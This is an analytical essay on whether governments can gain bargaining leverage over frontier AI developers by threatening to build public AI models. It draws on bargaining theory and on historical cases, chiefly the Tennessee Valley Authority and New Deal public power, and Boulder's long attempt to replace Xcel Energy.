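# Public AI alternatives as bargaining leverage over frontier developers

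## How an alternative supplier changes a bargain

A public alternative is a service that a government builds, owns or funds and that can at least partly replace what a private supplier sells. Governments have built or threatened to build such alternatives in electricity, medicines, health insurance and office software. Some wanted to serve people whom private firms had left out, and some wanted better terms from those firms. The same idea now comes up in artificial intelligence, where a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. Policy writers call these companies frontier developers. A state that relies on their models may want promises that their standard terms do not contain.

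Suppose a government wants a frontier developer to let outside experts test each new model for dangerous abilities before release, and to guarantee that hospitals and ministries will not suddenly lose the service. The developer declines, and the government says that unless it agrees, the government will build a public model and move its agencies onto it. Economists have studied since the 1950s whether threats like this change what the other side will agree to, and much of what they found is discouraging for a government whose alternative is weak or only planned.

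Threatening to build a public alternative differs from a state's other ways of influencing a company. The alternative reduces the state's need for the company but leaves it in private hands and free to refuse the state's terms. Regulation, by contrast, requires every firm of a certain kind to do something and punishes those that do not. A state using its buying power attaches conditions to its purchases and can switch to another private seller. An equity stake makes the state a part-owner, with a share of the profits and perhaps a vote. Nationalization transfers the company to the state.

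Governments combine these instruments, and some writers define the terms broadly. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that the nationalization of AI has already begun, if the term covers equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on public contracts and state control over computing power. Narrower definitions are more useful for analyzing leverage, because the instruments can work against each other. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake, and Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a one-time 50 percent tax on AI companies, payable in stock. A state that owns 5 percent of a developer bears 5 percent of any loss the developer suffers from competition with a public model. A larger stake would make the state even more reluctant to compete. Senator Angus King of Maine sees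 a similar conflict when the state writes rules for a company it partly owns.

### What an outside option is worth

A party's outside option is what it gets if it leaves a negotiation and takes its best alternative. Suppose an agreement between the government and the developer is worth 100 to the two of them together. If neither has an outside option and they are equally patient, they split it 50/50. Now suppose the government could build a public model that would be worth 30 to it after building costs, while the developer still has no outside option.

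Under one familiar rule, each side first takes what it could get alone, and the two then split the rest evenly. The government takes 30 plus half of the remaining 70, so it ends with 65 and the developer with 35. This split-the-difference rule is an application of the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. His solution picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Here that product is (x − 30)(100 − x), where x is the government's share, and it peaks at x = 65. Under this rule, even a poor public model raises the government's share, because each extra point of value in the alternative adds half a point to it.

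The problem is treating the outside option as the point of disagreement. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) modelled bargaining as a series of alternating offers. They considered two pressures that might push the parties to settle: impatience and the risk that the talks collapse.

The first factor is impatience. One side proposes a division, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer a round later, when the deal is worth slightly less to both. A fraction δ of the value, say 0.98, survives each round of delay, and x is the share a side can expect when it proposes. The responder will accept anything worth at least δx, because it could get that much by refusing and proposing next. The proposer therefore keeps 1 − δx. This must equal x, so x = 1/(1 + δ), which is about 50.5 percent here and gets closer to half as the rounds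 get shorter.

The government can expect about 50 if it keeps bargaining, so it would never leave for an alternative worth 30. The developer can therefore ignore a threat to leave, and the alternative gains the government nothing. The developer has to improve its offer only if the alternative is worth more than 50, and then only by enough to keep the government from leaving. Economists call this the outside-option principle.

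| Value of the government's alternative | Government's share, split-the-difference | Government's share, outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 80 | 90 | 80 |

Under the outside-option principle, a government gains no leverage by funding an alternative that stays below the threshold, though it may gain other things, such as trained staff. A government that believed in split-the-difference would fund half-measures because it would expect each one to add some leverage.

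The threshold depends on how patient each side is. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), shows that when offers follow each other very quickly, each side's share is the other side's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. Suppose the government's agencies already depend on the service, so that delay reduces the deal's value to the government at a rate of 10 percent a month, and to the developer at only 5 percent. The government then gets 5/(5 + 10), or a third of the deal. If the whole deal is worth 100, an alternative worth 40 would raise the government's share from 33 to 40. The same alternative would not help a government as patient as the developer, which would already get 50. So the states with most to gain from a modest public model may be the ones already in a weak position.

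An outside event, such as an election, a scandal or an export ban, may end the talks before the sides agree. What each side would then be left with also affects the split, even if neither would choose it. The survey's formula weights this fallback by λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which such events occur and ρ is the discount rate. If the two rates are equal, a fallback of 30 counts as 15, and the government gets 15 plus half of the remaining 85, which is 57.5. If λ is much larger than ρ, the fallback counts almost in full, and the government gets close to 65.

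What each side receives during the talks also affects the bargain. For wage bargaining, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein start the split from what each side receives while a strike lasts. By the same reasoning, a public model that already handles part of a ministry's work during a dispute increases the government's share, even if the ministry would never want to rely on it permanently. A public model that is only planned doesn't have this effect, because it can't do any of the ministry's work during the dispute.

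People in laboratories behave only roughly like the players in these models. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) had subjects bargain in a game where a player could go elsewhere. They compared the deals with a split-the-difference forecast, which they thought a naive use of Nash's solution, and a strategic forecast, in which the outside option makes no difference unless the bargainer would really take it. The strategic forecast did well.

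A later, broader experiment gave the theory less support. Kahn and Murnighan's *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (1993) varied the cost of delay, the outside options, the chance of sudden termination and who moved first, in combination. The outcomes largely refuted the theory's exact predictions, and the bargainers often wasted part of what they could have shared. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players who had one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between two set-ups when the theory predicted a larger difference. It seems reasonable to trust the model on the direction of an effect but to be wary of its exact numbers.

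The order of moves also matters. In the standard version, a party can leave only after refusing an offer from the other side, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Avner Shaked changed this so that a party could leave as soon as the other side refused its offer, as a caller can by hanging up the telephone. The game then has several possible outcomes, and in some of them the other side believes that a party making a final offer will leave if it is refused. A minister who must report to parliament the next morning may be closer to Shaked's version than to the standard one.

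### What the developer will pay to avoid a rival

A developer that cares only about expected profit will accept a particular promise only if c is at most p × L, where c is what the promise costs the developer, p is the chance that the government builds a working alternative after a refusal, and L is what the developer would then lose.

With p = 0.2 and L = $2 billion, p × L is $400 million. A testing programme that costs $50 million in staff time and delay is well below that limit. Holding each new model back for six months would cost $600 million in lost sales, so the developer would rather refuse and accept the risk from the rival. To get the longer delay, the government would have to raise p to 0.3 or increase L.

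The chance p is the probability that the government goes ahead multiplied by the probability that the resulting model is good enough to use. If these are 50 percent and 40 percent, p is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Making construction certain would double p, and so would raising the chance of a usable model from 40 to 80 percent. That second chance depends more on engineers and computing power than on political will, so a government that talks only about its determination is addressing only the first.

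L is also easy to overstate, because it covers only what the developer would lose to the public model. That might include the government's own contracts, the private customers who follow, and the price cuts needed to keep the rest. c and L can also arise in different markets. Guaranteeing service to one country's hospitals costs the developer money in that country, where it would also lose business to the public model. A promise to test every model before release, or to delay release, can cost the developer money in every market, while a single state can usually threaten only the sales within its borders. A middle-sized country should therefore find it easier to extract promises about access than promises about safety.

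Strictly, p should measure how much an agreement lowers the chance of a working public rival. Many governments want their own model for independence and may build it whatever the developer does. If the chance of a rival is 20 percent after a refusal and 15 percent after an agreement, the agreement lowers the risk by only 5 percentage points. At L = $2 billion, that reduction is worth $100 million, a quarter of the earlier figure. A government that announces it will build in any case gives up most of this kind of leverage, although it may gain a different kind once the service is running.

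### Why a threat has to be worth carrying out

The developer's estimate of p depends on what it thinks the government would do after the developer refuses. Suppose a public model would cost $3 billion and would be worth $2.5 billion more to the government than continuing with the private service on the old terms. Building it would then lose the government $500 million. A sensible treasury would not do that, and the developer knows it, so p is close to zero however large L is. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein write that the other side can dismiss such a threat as "mere bombast". A threat is credible if the other side believes it, either because carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest when the time came or because the threatener can no longer back out.

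The economist Thomas Schelling studied how negotiators can gain by limiting their own options. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls the idea, from graduate school, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A general who burns the bridges behind the army worsens its position but makes its threat to stand and fight more credible. The Nobel Prize committee's account of Schelling's work notes that a firm's owners may similarly gain by sending a manager with limited powers to negotiate. A legislature could do the same by forbidding ministries to buy any model that outside experts have not tested, so that a minister negotiating with a developer could not waive the testing.

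Money already spent has a similar effect. Suppose the government spends $1 billion of the $3 billion model's cost before the talks begin, on things it cannot resell. After a refusal, it needs to spend only another $2 billion to obtain something worth $2.5 billion, so it will finish the model, and the developer can work this out too. The model still costs more in total than it is worth, but the government has already spent the part that might have stopped it from building.

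The literature on sunk cost mostly looks at this from the other side of the market. Dixit's paper on entry deterrence (1979; journal version 1980) considers an established firm that acts before a possible rival arrives, to change what the rival expects to find. A frontier developer can likewise sign ministries to long contracts, offer schools cheap access or build computing capacity ahead of demand. Each step lowers the $2.5 billion that a public model would be worth, so the developer may be making the government's threat less attractive to carry out even as the government makes it more believable.

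Making a binding commitment also carries a risk. Vincent Crawford studied bargainers who commit themselves to demands without knowing how hard it will be to back down. Some of them end in deadlock, as the 1989 survey reports, and making it harder to back down does not necessarily make deadlock less common. A government that has publicly sworn never to buy an untested model may have no model to use while its public project is still years from completion.

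Whether a government could skip the spending and rely on the mere possibility of its entering the market depends on conditions that William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig set out in their 1982 book on contestable markets. *Contestable Markets* (Baumol, 1982) defines such a market as one with absolutely free entry and costless exit. An outsider who sees an excessive profit can enter, undercut the incumbent, collect the gain and leave with its money intact before prices change. Even a monopolist then has to keep its prices down, because any excess would attract an entrant.

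The conclusion depends on firms being able to leave the market at little cost, and Baumol warned that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable. Baumol and Lee (1991), in *Contestable Markets, Trade, and Development*, add that markets with heavy sunk costs and few advance contracts will be far from perfectly contestable. By then, economists agreed that air travel was considerably less contestable than many had thought when the United States deregulated it. They still disagreed about how much small departures from perfect contestability matter. Marius Schwartz and Robert Reynolds argued that even a slight imperfection could change behaviour a great deal, while studies by Ioannis Kessides suggested that the effects are small.

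Training a large AI model involves substantial sunk costs. An entrant can sell its chips or rent them out, but it cannot recover what it spent on electricity and researchers' time for a model nobody uses. A government therefore puts little pressure on existing developers just by being able to build a model, because they have reason to doubt that it will take on those costs. The threat is more convincing when the project is half finished, since the government has already spent some of the money.

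A government has an advantage that most entrants lack because it is its own customer. Baumol and Lee point out that a newcomer who signs up customers in advance is safe from an incumbent's retaliatory price cuts, and a government can commit its agencies to the public model before development begins. It can also reduce its sunk costs by starting from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run, but it would then depend on what other developers choose to release.

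### A yardstick that already operates

A public supplier can influence private ones without threatening anything. If it is already running, it serves as a yardstick, because its prices and conduct show what private suppliers could do. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) formalised this idea for regulated monopolies. A monopoly whose permitted price follows its own costs has little reason to cut them, since the price falls too. Shleifer's proposal ties each firm's price to the costs of other, identical firms. If the others produce at 10 and one firm cuts its cost to 8, it still receives 10 and keeps the 2. Every firm has the same incentive, and in equilibrium each puts the efficient amount of effort into cutting costs. Shleifer identified a very similar scheme in Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, which paid hospitals a set rate for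 each diagnosis.

Shleifer's firms need not be public, and a regulator sets their prices, but the information gained by comparing firms carries over to a public alternative. A developer may insist that outside testing would take four months and be very expensive. If a public model has gone through the same tests in three weeks, with published accounts, that argument becomes hard to sustain before a parliament or a regulator. Merely threatening to build a public model produces no such evidence. The yardstick also avoids the credibility problem, because it does not depend on anyone's belief about what the government will do next.

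The weak point is whether public and frontier models are comparable. Shleifer's mechanism works for identical firms and extends to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. Public models such as Switzerland's Apertus already exist, but a frontier developer can fairly answer that what is cheap for a modest model is expensive for its own. Outsiders will struggle to tell how much of the difference in cost comes from the difference in capability. A public model is probably a better yardstick for terms of service, such as notice before a shutdown, than for safety work that grows with a model's capability.

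### Making a concession hold

If the threat works and the developer agrees, the government may still have no more than a statement. A commitment is enforceable if someone can tell when it has been breached and a court, a regulator or the other party can impose a consequence. A promise to "act responsibly" meets neither condition. An enforceable promise would be to give the national testing body access thirty days before release, or pay $20 million.

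A contract is the most direct form of commitment. The government buys the service on terms that include the promise, and a developer that breaks it must pay damages or loses the business. Kalash proposes terms of this kind for developers that receive public money or computing power: a duty to keep critical public services running, and an escrow arrangement, in which a third party holds safety documents or essential parts of the model and releases them under agreed conditions. But a contract ends, and it usually binds the developer only towards the customer who signed it.

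A government can make the promise a condition of a licence or franchise that the company needs. For example, a city that lets a private utility run wires under its streets can write duties into the franchise, and fine the utility or decline to renew if it fails to meet them. This works where the company cannot operate without the permission, but a developer that sells over the internet may need little from a particular state unless it wants to build a data centre there or the state has a licensing law for AI.

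The government can also make the promise through a statute with a trigger, which sets out in advance what happens if a defined event occurs. Parliament might provide that if no developer has signed a testing agreement by the first of January, the treasury releases $2 billion for a public model. Such a law binds the government as well as the company, as Schelling's argument requires, because the minister no longer decides after a refusal whether building the model is still worth it. A later parliament could still repeal the law, but repeal takes time and votes.

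Whether a developer's promise is a public statement or a contract matters most after the government has stopped threatening. Suppose the developer in the earlier example agrees to guarantee service to public hospitals, which costs it $80 million a year for five years. The total is $400 million, equal to its expected loss from the threat, p × L. After a year, the government closes its project and lets the engineers go. The chance of a public rival, p, falls to zero, so p × L does too, but keeping the promise would still cost the developer $320 million. If the promise was only a public statement, the developer can quietly drop it, saving that sum and losing some goodwill. A contract that costs it more than $80 million for each year of default would hold it to the guarantee for the full five years. At renewal, the government would have to negotiate without an alternative. That is a reason to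 look closely at what a city such as Boulder, Colorado, had in writing when it gave up its attempt to replace the utility Xcel Energy.

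## Public electricity in the United States in the 1930s

In 1932 private companies generated nearly all the electricity in the United States. Towns and cities owned about half of the country's electric utilities, but these were small and produced only 5 percent of the total, as Reavis notes in *The History of Economic Thought Surrounding the Public Utility Holding Company Act*. Holding companies, which own shares in other firms, controlled more than three-quarters of the output. Thirty-seven states had commissions to keep rates reasonable. Franklin Roosevelt, then governor of New York and the Democratic candidate for president, thought that many of them had failed, often because the companies had chosen the commissioners.

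In his *Campaign Address in Portland, Oregon on Public Utilities* (September 1932), Roosevelt proposed stricter regulation, backed by the right of any community unhappy with its private supplier to vote to set up its own utility. He called this right a "birch rod" in the cupboard, for use only when scolding had failed. Communities would seldom need it, he argued, because in most cases the mere fact that voters could create their own utility would guarantee good service and low rates.

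Roosevelt also wanted the federal government to develop water power at four sites: the St. Lawrence River, Muscle Shoals in Alabama, Boulder Dam on the Colorado, and the Columbia River. He said each would be "forever a national yardstick to prevent extortion against the public". He also called a town's own plant a "yardstick", and so did not distinguish the threat to build a rival from the example of one already operating. But he thought utilities should as a rule stay private, and that private firms should have the first opportunity to transmit and distribute federal power.

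### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The Army Corps of Engineers began building a dam at Muscle Shoals in 1918 to power munitions plants, but the war ended soon afterwards. Congress then argued for years over whether to sell the dam, as Schmalensee (2016) recounts in *Socialism for Red States in the Electric Utility Industry*. Presidents Coolidge and Hoover both blocked bills for permanent public operation, Hoover because he thought the government should regulate power companies, not compete with them. Taxpayers had therefore already paid for the dam when Roosevelt took office in 1933. If the government had still needed to spend that money, a threat to sell public power might have looked like a bluff. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) that year to run the dam and build more.

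David Lilienthal, the TVA director in charge of power, set its rates before it had generated any electricity. A household using 1,200 kilowatt-hours a year would pay its local distributor 2.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to the magazine Financial History (2022). The national average was about 5.5 cents. Tupelo, Mississippi, became the first city to buy TVA power, in February 1934, and a Memphis newspaper compared the monthly bills that households in the two cities would pay. The TVA reproduces the newspaper's figures in its history of the Memphis campaign, and the last column is calculated from them.

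| Monthly use | Tupelo | Memphis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kilowatt-hours (five rooms) | $0.75 | $1.10 | 32% |
| 45 kilowatt-hours (six rooms) | $1.35 | $2.47 | 45% |
| 116 kilowatt-hours (ten rooms) | $2.82 | $5.98 | 53% |

A Memphis voter could understand this table without knowing utility accounting. In November 1934 the city voted by a large majority to join the TVA system, though it did not take over its private supplier's network until 1939.

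Some of the TVA's customers had no private service to compare it with. In Alcorn County, Mississippi, which had more than 3,000 farms, the private company's plant served fewer than 100 families, and only ten farms used electric motors, according to the TVA. Better terms from that company would have done little for the families it didn't serve. The county became the test site for a cooperative owned by its customers, a model that federal officials then spread across the country.

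### What Commonwealth and Southern did

Most of the private power companies around the TVA belonged to Commonwealth and Southern, a holding company whose president was Wendell Willkie. In October 1933 Willkie offered to buy all the power the TVA's plants would generate for about $500,000 a year, according to Financial History. His offer was close to the arrangement Roosevelt had described in Portland, with public dams and private distribution. Lilienthal answered by announcing the contract with Tupelo. He then proposed that the TVA use eminent domain, the state's power to take private property for compensation, to acquire transmission lines in several counties.

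Under an agreement reached in January 1934, Willkie's companies sold lines and local systems in parts of Alabama, Mississippi and Tennessee to the TVA, and each side was to keep out of the other's territory for a limited time. The sale, made while the companies faced a threat of compulsory purchase, gave the TVA some of its first market.

The private companies also lowered their rates. Alabama Power and Tennessee Electric Power, both subsidiaries of Commonwealth and Southern, cut theirs by an average of 30 percent, according to Financial History, and their customers used more electricity as a result. These cuts were the largest documented concession of the period, but they did not stop the TVA from expanding, and Tennessee Electric Power had left the business by the end of 1939.

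Willkie's companies could not keep the TVA out for long by cutting prices, but they had good reason to cut them while their customers could see cheaper rates in the next county and vote to leave. The 30 percent cut therefore looks more like a response to existing and expected competition than part of a bargain in which the government agreed to hold back.

### Federal money for town systems

Where the Tennessee Valley Authority's lines did not reach, the threat of public competition with private utilities came from the Public Works Administration (PWA), which Roosevelt's government set up in 1933 to create jobs through construction. The PWA gave loans and grants to towns that wanted their own electric systems. In *Alabama Power Co. v. Ickes* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court described the terms for four Alabama towns. The PWA would buy each town's bonds, secured by the electric system's future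 revenues, and donate 30 or 45 percent of the cost of labour and materials.

A grant of that size could make a town's empty threat to build its own power system credible. Suppose a system would cost $1 million in labour and materials and be worth $700,000 to the town. Without a grant, the town would lose $300,000 by building it, so the private company could ignore the threat. With a 45 percent grant, the town would pay $550,000 and gain $150,000.

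Harold Ickes, who ran the PWA, encouraged cities dissatisfied with their private supplier's rates to apply. Reavis, citing Emmons's *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition* (1993), reports that in some places the application alone led the company to lower its rates. These cuts are the closest thing in the record to a pure threat effect, because nobody had yet built anything in those places. Reavis's paper is a graduate student's survey and does not give the number of places or the size of the cuts. The companies called the practice extortion, which at least suggests that they took the applications seriously.

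Companies elsewhere yielded to less specific pressure. Floyd Carlisle of Consolidated Gas in New York offered to postpone a request for higher rates and to adopt a plan of progressive reductions, starting with an immediate cut. In *Peace from Potomac*, Time aptly called this a victory for "Regulation-by-Agitation". The agitation included much more than the prospect of a public plant, so the episode is weak evidence of how much that prospect alone influenced the company.

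Roosevelt had expected that towns would seldom need to use their power to set up public utilities, but American towns held more than 550 elections on municipal ownership between 1934 and 1939. Schmalensee links these elections to the "preference clause", which gave public distributors first claim on cheap federal power. So private power companies had to take the possibility of a vote seriously, at least where federal power was available.

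How well a rate cut lasted depended on existing institutions. The PWA's loan agreements gave it no control over rates, and a company that cut its prices to head off an application had not necessarily promised to keep them low. But in a state with a working commission, the company would usually have had to justify any later increase. Roosevelt thought this kind of regulation was too weak to bring rates down, but it could still make raising them again harder.

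Congress later weakened the threat by telling the PWA to reject a town's application unless the town had first tried and failed to buy the private system at a reasonable price. A company loses much less by selling at a fair price than by competing with a subsidized duplicate, so it will concede less to avoid a sale.

### Lawsuits and the sale of 1939

The companies could not stop a town from voting, but they could sue, and for several years this worked well. Preferred shareholders of Alabama Power sued to cancel the company's January 1934 contract with the TVA. In 1935 the district court in *Ashwander v. Tennessee Valley Authority* reasoned that if the TVA's electricity business was unlawful, PWA loans to towns that would distribute its power were open to the same objection. The court made an order blocking those loans depend on the outcome of the main case. The Supreme Court upheld the contract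 in February 1936. It held that the government could sell power from the Muscle Shoals dam and buy lines to carry it, but did not rule on the rest of the TVA's programme.

A group of private companies then challenged that programme, and in December 1936 a district court temporarily barred some of the TVA's operations. Other injunctions stopped the PWA and the Treasury from disbursing money for power projects. Government lawyers did not ask the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to lift these injunctions, in *Metropolitan-Edison Co. v. Ickes*, until the Supreme Court had decided the Alabama Power case in January 1938. Until then, even a town that had voted for a power project and won a federal grant for it could be unable to build.

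Alabama Power lost because its franchises were not exclusive and state law allowed the towns to compete with it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the company did not have "a right to be immune from lawful municipal competition". The justices compared the company to a grocer who sues to stop a lender from financing a rival shop.

They also relied on the trial court's findings that the towns had acted of their own free will and that federal officials were not trying to regulate rates or promote municipal ownership. They added that coercion or conspiracy would have made it a different case. The findings seem at odds with Emmons's account of Ickes urging dissatisfied cities to apply. The reasoning also suggests a legal limit on this sort of leverage. If Ickes had openly offered to withhold a town's grant in return for lower rates, the government's defence might have been much weaker.

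In January 1939, the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to the TVA itself in *Tennessee Electric Power Co. v. TVA*, holding that companies without exclusive franchises had no standing to challenge its competition. With no legal route left, Willkie sold Tennessee Electric Power to the TVA and local public systems that August for about $78.6 million.

Public power in Tennessee has lasted. Schmalensee estimates that in recent years federal sales there equaled 94 percent of the state's retail sales. Republican lawmakers were among those who defended the TVA when President Obama raised the possibility of selling it in 2013. But Roosevelt's attempts to create similar authorities elsewhere had failed by 1938, in disputes with Congress.

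### Whether the yardstick was fair

The companies objected that the TVA's rates were no guide to what electricity should cost, because the TVA did not bear the costs of a private firm. Part of their complaint was that federal utilities can borrow at below-market rates. Schmalensee cites an official estimate that this subsidy was worth between $119 million and $668 million in 2010. A dam also controls floods and helps shipping, so someone has to decide how much of its cost to charge to electricity. If a dam costs $100 million and the accountants assign half of that to navigation and flood control, electricity customers have to repay only $50 million, whereas a private company has to recover the full cost of a coal plant from its customers.

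Another objection to Lilienthal's first tariff is that, according to Financial History, he based it on the costs he assumed the TVA would have once its plants reached their best operating rates, rather than on its costs at the time. A private company that priced this way would have needed investors willing to wait for returns.

The best reply to the objection about cost is that the TVA was testing demand as much as cost. Lilienthal had predicted that cheap electricity would lead households to use far more of it, spreading the fixed cost of wires and generators over more units. Between 1933 and 1936, annual use doubled in most of the areas the TVA served. The TVA's power business ran a combined deficit of about $749,000 over its first six years, then earned $1.44 million in fiscal 1939. Because the TVA had cheap federal capital, those results do not answer the objection. But consumption also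 rose at Alabama Power and Tennessee Electric Power, which had no such advantage, after they cut their rates.

So the yardstick was fairly good evidence that private utilities had underestimated how much electricity customers would buy at a lower price, but poor evidence of what their electricity should cost. Shleifer's method depends on correcting for differences between firms, and the two sides could not agree on the corrections.

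### How much the threat contributed

Electricity was getting cheaper before the TVA existed. In *25% Decrease in Electric Rates*, an advertisement in The Southern Israelite (1932), Georgia Power, also a Commonwealth and Southern company, reported that the average price its household customers paid was 25 percent lower than in 1928. Across the country, the average household price fell by roughly a fifth, from about 5.5 cents in 1933 to about 4.3 cents in 1937. Some of the 30 percent cut at Alabama Power and Tennessee Electric Power would probably have happened without the TVA.

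Average prices can mislead, because utilities charged less for each additional unit. In Tupelo, 20 kilowatt-hours cost 3.75 cents each and 116 cost 2.43 cents each. A household that moved from the lower level to the higher would have seen its average price fall by 35 percent without any change in the tariff. The average therefore fell as families bought refrigerators and irons. Companies also had their own reasons to encourage greater use. Kennedy's *The Objective Rate Plan for Reducing the Price of Residential Electricity* (1937) describes Alabama Power's 1933 plan, which aimed to raise household sales and so reduce the cost of each unit. Since Congress created the TVA in the same year, it is hard to know how much fear of the TVA motivated the plan and how much it was simply good business.

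Regulators were also pushing rates down. In February 1935 the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, set maximum rates by ordinance, and Mississippi Power took it to court. A stricter commission also had considerable room to cut rates, which companies justified by the return they needed on their capital assets. Jenness (1938) reports in *Economic Aspects of the Federal Government's Power Program* that federal investigators found 22.1 percent of the operating companies' capital assets were write-ups, increases in book value with no real investment behind them. Jenness concluded that private ownership under adequate regulation was still the best way to supply cheap electricity widely.

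Regulation and public competition could also work together, which makes their effects harder to separate. When a publicly owned utility opened in Crisp County, Georgia, its prices were 10 to 15 percent below Georgia Power's, and full-page advertisements soon announced a 50 percent cut. Reavis writes that the state commission ordered Georgia Power to show why it should not make the same cut across the state, but the company obtained an injunction. The commission could use the public plant as a comparison but still lacked the power to act on it.

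Statistical studies support Roosevelt's general approach. Emmons found that bringing direct and indirect competition into the industry produced better results than the usual policy of regulating each utility as a natural monopoly. Roosevelt's measures against holding companies, however, had no measurable effect on rates. A later study, Emmons (1997), used data on utilities in cities of at least 50,000 people in 1930 and 1942. Because low prices raise consumption, and high consumption lowers unit costs and therefore prices, a simple comparison of prices may not separate the two effects. Emmons therefore estimated supply and demand together, and found that regulation, public ownership and competition each reduced prices.

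These results concern public utilities and competitors that existed. *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity* (Kitchens and Jaworski, 2016) provides the most relevant evidence on the threat of public supply alone, using prices from more than 15,000 markets. Earlier work on large cities had found public suppliers cheaper. Across nearly the whole country, the gap between public and private prices was small in 1935 and negligible in 1940 at typical levels of use. Kitchens and Jaworski regard this as consistent with Roosevelt's prediction. In their interpretation, private companies kept their prices down because towns could replace them, while elections and the growth of private supply put pressure on the public systems.

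Equal prices would also appear if the threat had no effect and public and private utilities had similar costs and regulators. A sharper test would compare private rates across states, because the law made the threat stronger in some than in others. In Ohio, Illinois and Colorado, a city could build a plant to compete with a private company, while in at least sixteen states local control over utilities depended on the state's approval. If the threat alone lowered prices, private companies in the first group should have charged less than similar companies in the second, even in towns that never held a vote.

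## Boulder's attempt to replace Xcel Energy

In the 1930s, Colorado was one of the states where a city could build a plant to compete with its private electricity supplier. When Boulder, a city near Denver, tried to replace its supplier, Xcel Energy, some eighty years later, it had to deal with a state regulator, a federal agency and several courts. After ten years it still did not know what the takeover would cost.

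Boulder's electricity supplier was Xcel Energy, a publicly traded company based in Minnesota. In August 2010 the city council decided not to ask voters to renew Xcel's franchise, the contract that let the company use city streets. Instead, the city would pursue municipalization, taking over Xcel's local network and running it. According to the City of Boulder's *Settlement Agreement* (2020), a main motive was to reduce the city's carbon footprint. Supporters also wanted more electricity generated locally and a say in how the grid was planned. In 2016 the council adopted a goal of 100 percent renewable electricity by 2030.

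Delay favoured Xcel after its franchise expired at the end of 2010. State law required the company to keep serving Boulder, so it kept its customers and their payments throughout the dispute. The city missed out on about $10 million worth of work to bury power lines, which Xcel funds only in cities with a franchise.

### Ten years of votes and lawsuits

Boulder's voters backed the effort several times, but by smaller margins after the first vote. In November 2010, 68.4 percent approved a tax to replace Xcel's franchise fee of about $4 million a year and fund research into alternatives. A year later, they narrowly authorized the city to form a utility and raised the tax by $1.9 million, as Utility Dive reported in October 2020. A 2017 vote to extend that funding was also close.

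According to Boulder Beat's *Boulder 101*, voters required the new utility to match Xcel's rates on the day of the takeover, keep the service reliable, and earn enough to cover its costs and debt with 25 percent to spare. In 2013 they also limited the debt for buying the network to $214 million. These limits protected residents from a bad deal, but they also meant Xcel could defeat the takeover just by getting the price high enough.

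Boulder tried to acquire Xcel's network through condemnation, an eminent domain lawsuit in which the court sets the price. In 2013 the state regulator, the Colorado Public Utilities Commission, ruled that it would decide which parts of the network the city could take. Boulder would also have to pay to replace any equipment that Xcel needed for customers outside the city. In 2014 the council formed a utility on paper and filed for condemnation. Xcel sued over the new utility, and that case lasted until 2019. In January 2015 the Boulder District Court told the city to go through the commission first.

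In November 2015 the commission ruled that Boulder could not condemn equipment serving customers outside the city, and that Xcel did not have to share it. The two systems would therefore have to be physically separate, with several new substations. Boulder applied again in 2016, and the commission conditionally approved the application in September 2017 and approved the list of assets in October 2019.

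By then the city had gone back to court. It offered Xcel $68.5 million for the network in April 2019 and $82 million in June, then filed for condemnation. The district court dismissed the case in September. Boulder appealed, raised its offer to $94 million and filed again in December. On April 14, 2020, the court put the new case on hold until the appeal was decided.

The attempt had cost Boulder $27.6 million, including staff time. More than $3.6 million of that went to Xcel for work on separating the two systems. Most of the money was spent finding out whether the city could take over the network and at what price, so it did little to make its threat to replace Xcel more believable. The city had engineering plans and an approved list of assets, but it still owned no poles or wires.

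Most of the expense still lay ahead. Boulder Beat put the price of the network at between $68.5 million, the city appraiser's figure, and $214 million, the limit set by voters. Separating the systems would cost about $180 million and starting the utility another $30 million, for a total of $278.5 million to $424 million. Xcel also wanted compensation for its future profits, which it estimated at up to $350 million. Boulder said it did not owe this. The city also faced "stranded costs" for the power plants and contracts that Xcel had taken on expecting to keep Boulder as a customer. Xcel had estimated these at $255 million to $335 million. The city expected to save about $30 million a year by buying renewable power elsewhere, so a $300 million award would have used up ten years of savings.

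### The talks of 2020

The tax that paid for the campaign was due to end in 2022. If voters rejected a settlement, the final cost estimates might be ready that year, but city staff thought they would more likely come later. Boulder could therefore run out of money for the campaign before voters knew how much the network would cost.

Then the pandemic cut the city's revenue. Council member Mark Wallach told the local newspaper that it had become hard to justify $4 million to $5 million a year in legal fees while the city was laying people off. *The inside story of how Boulder and Xcel reached a settlement*, a Boulder Weekly article that drew on hundreds of city documents, quotes Wallach as saying, "In a lot of ways, COVID was probably the motivating force here." Alice Jackson, president of Xcel's Colorado company, denied that the city's finances had influenced Xcel and pointed instead to a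 lull in the litigation and a wish for better relations with the community.

On April 20, six days after the court put the condemnation case on hold, Jackson asked Mayor Sam Weaver and council member Bob Yates to stay on after a video call about grid planning, and proposed a settlement. The two sides had negotiated several times before, and in 2017 the council had voted 6–3 against sending a settlement to voters. This time the council voted 7–2 to put the settlement on the ballot, and it passed in November 2020 with about 53 percent of the vote.

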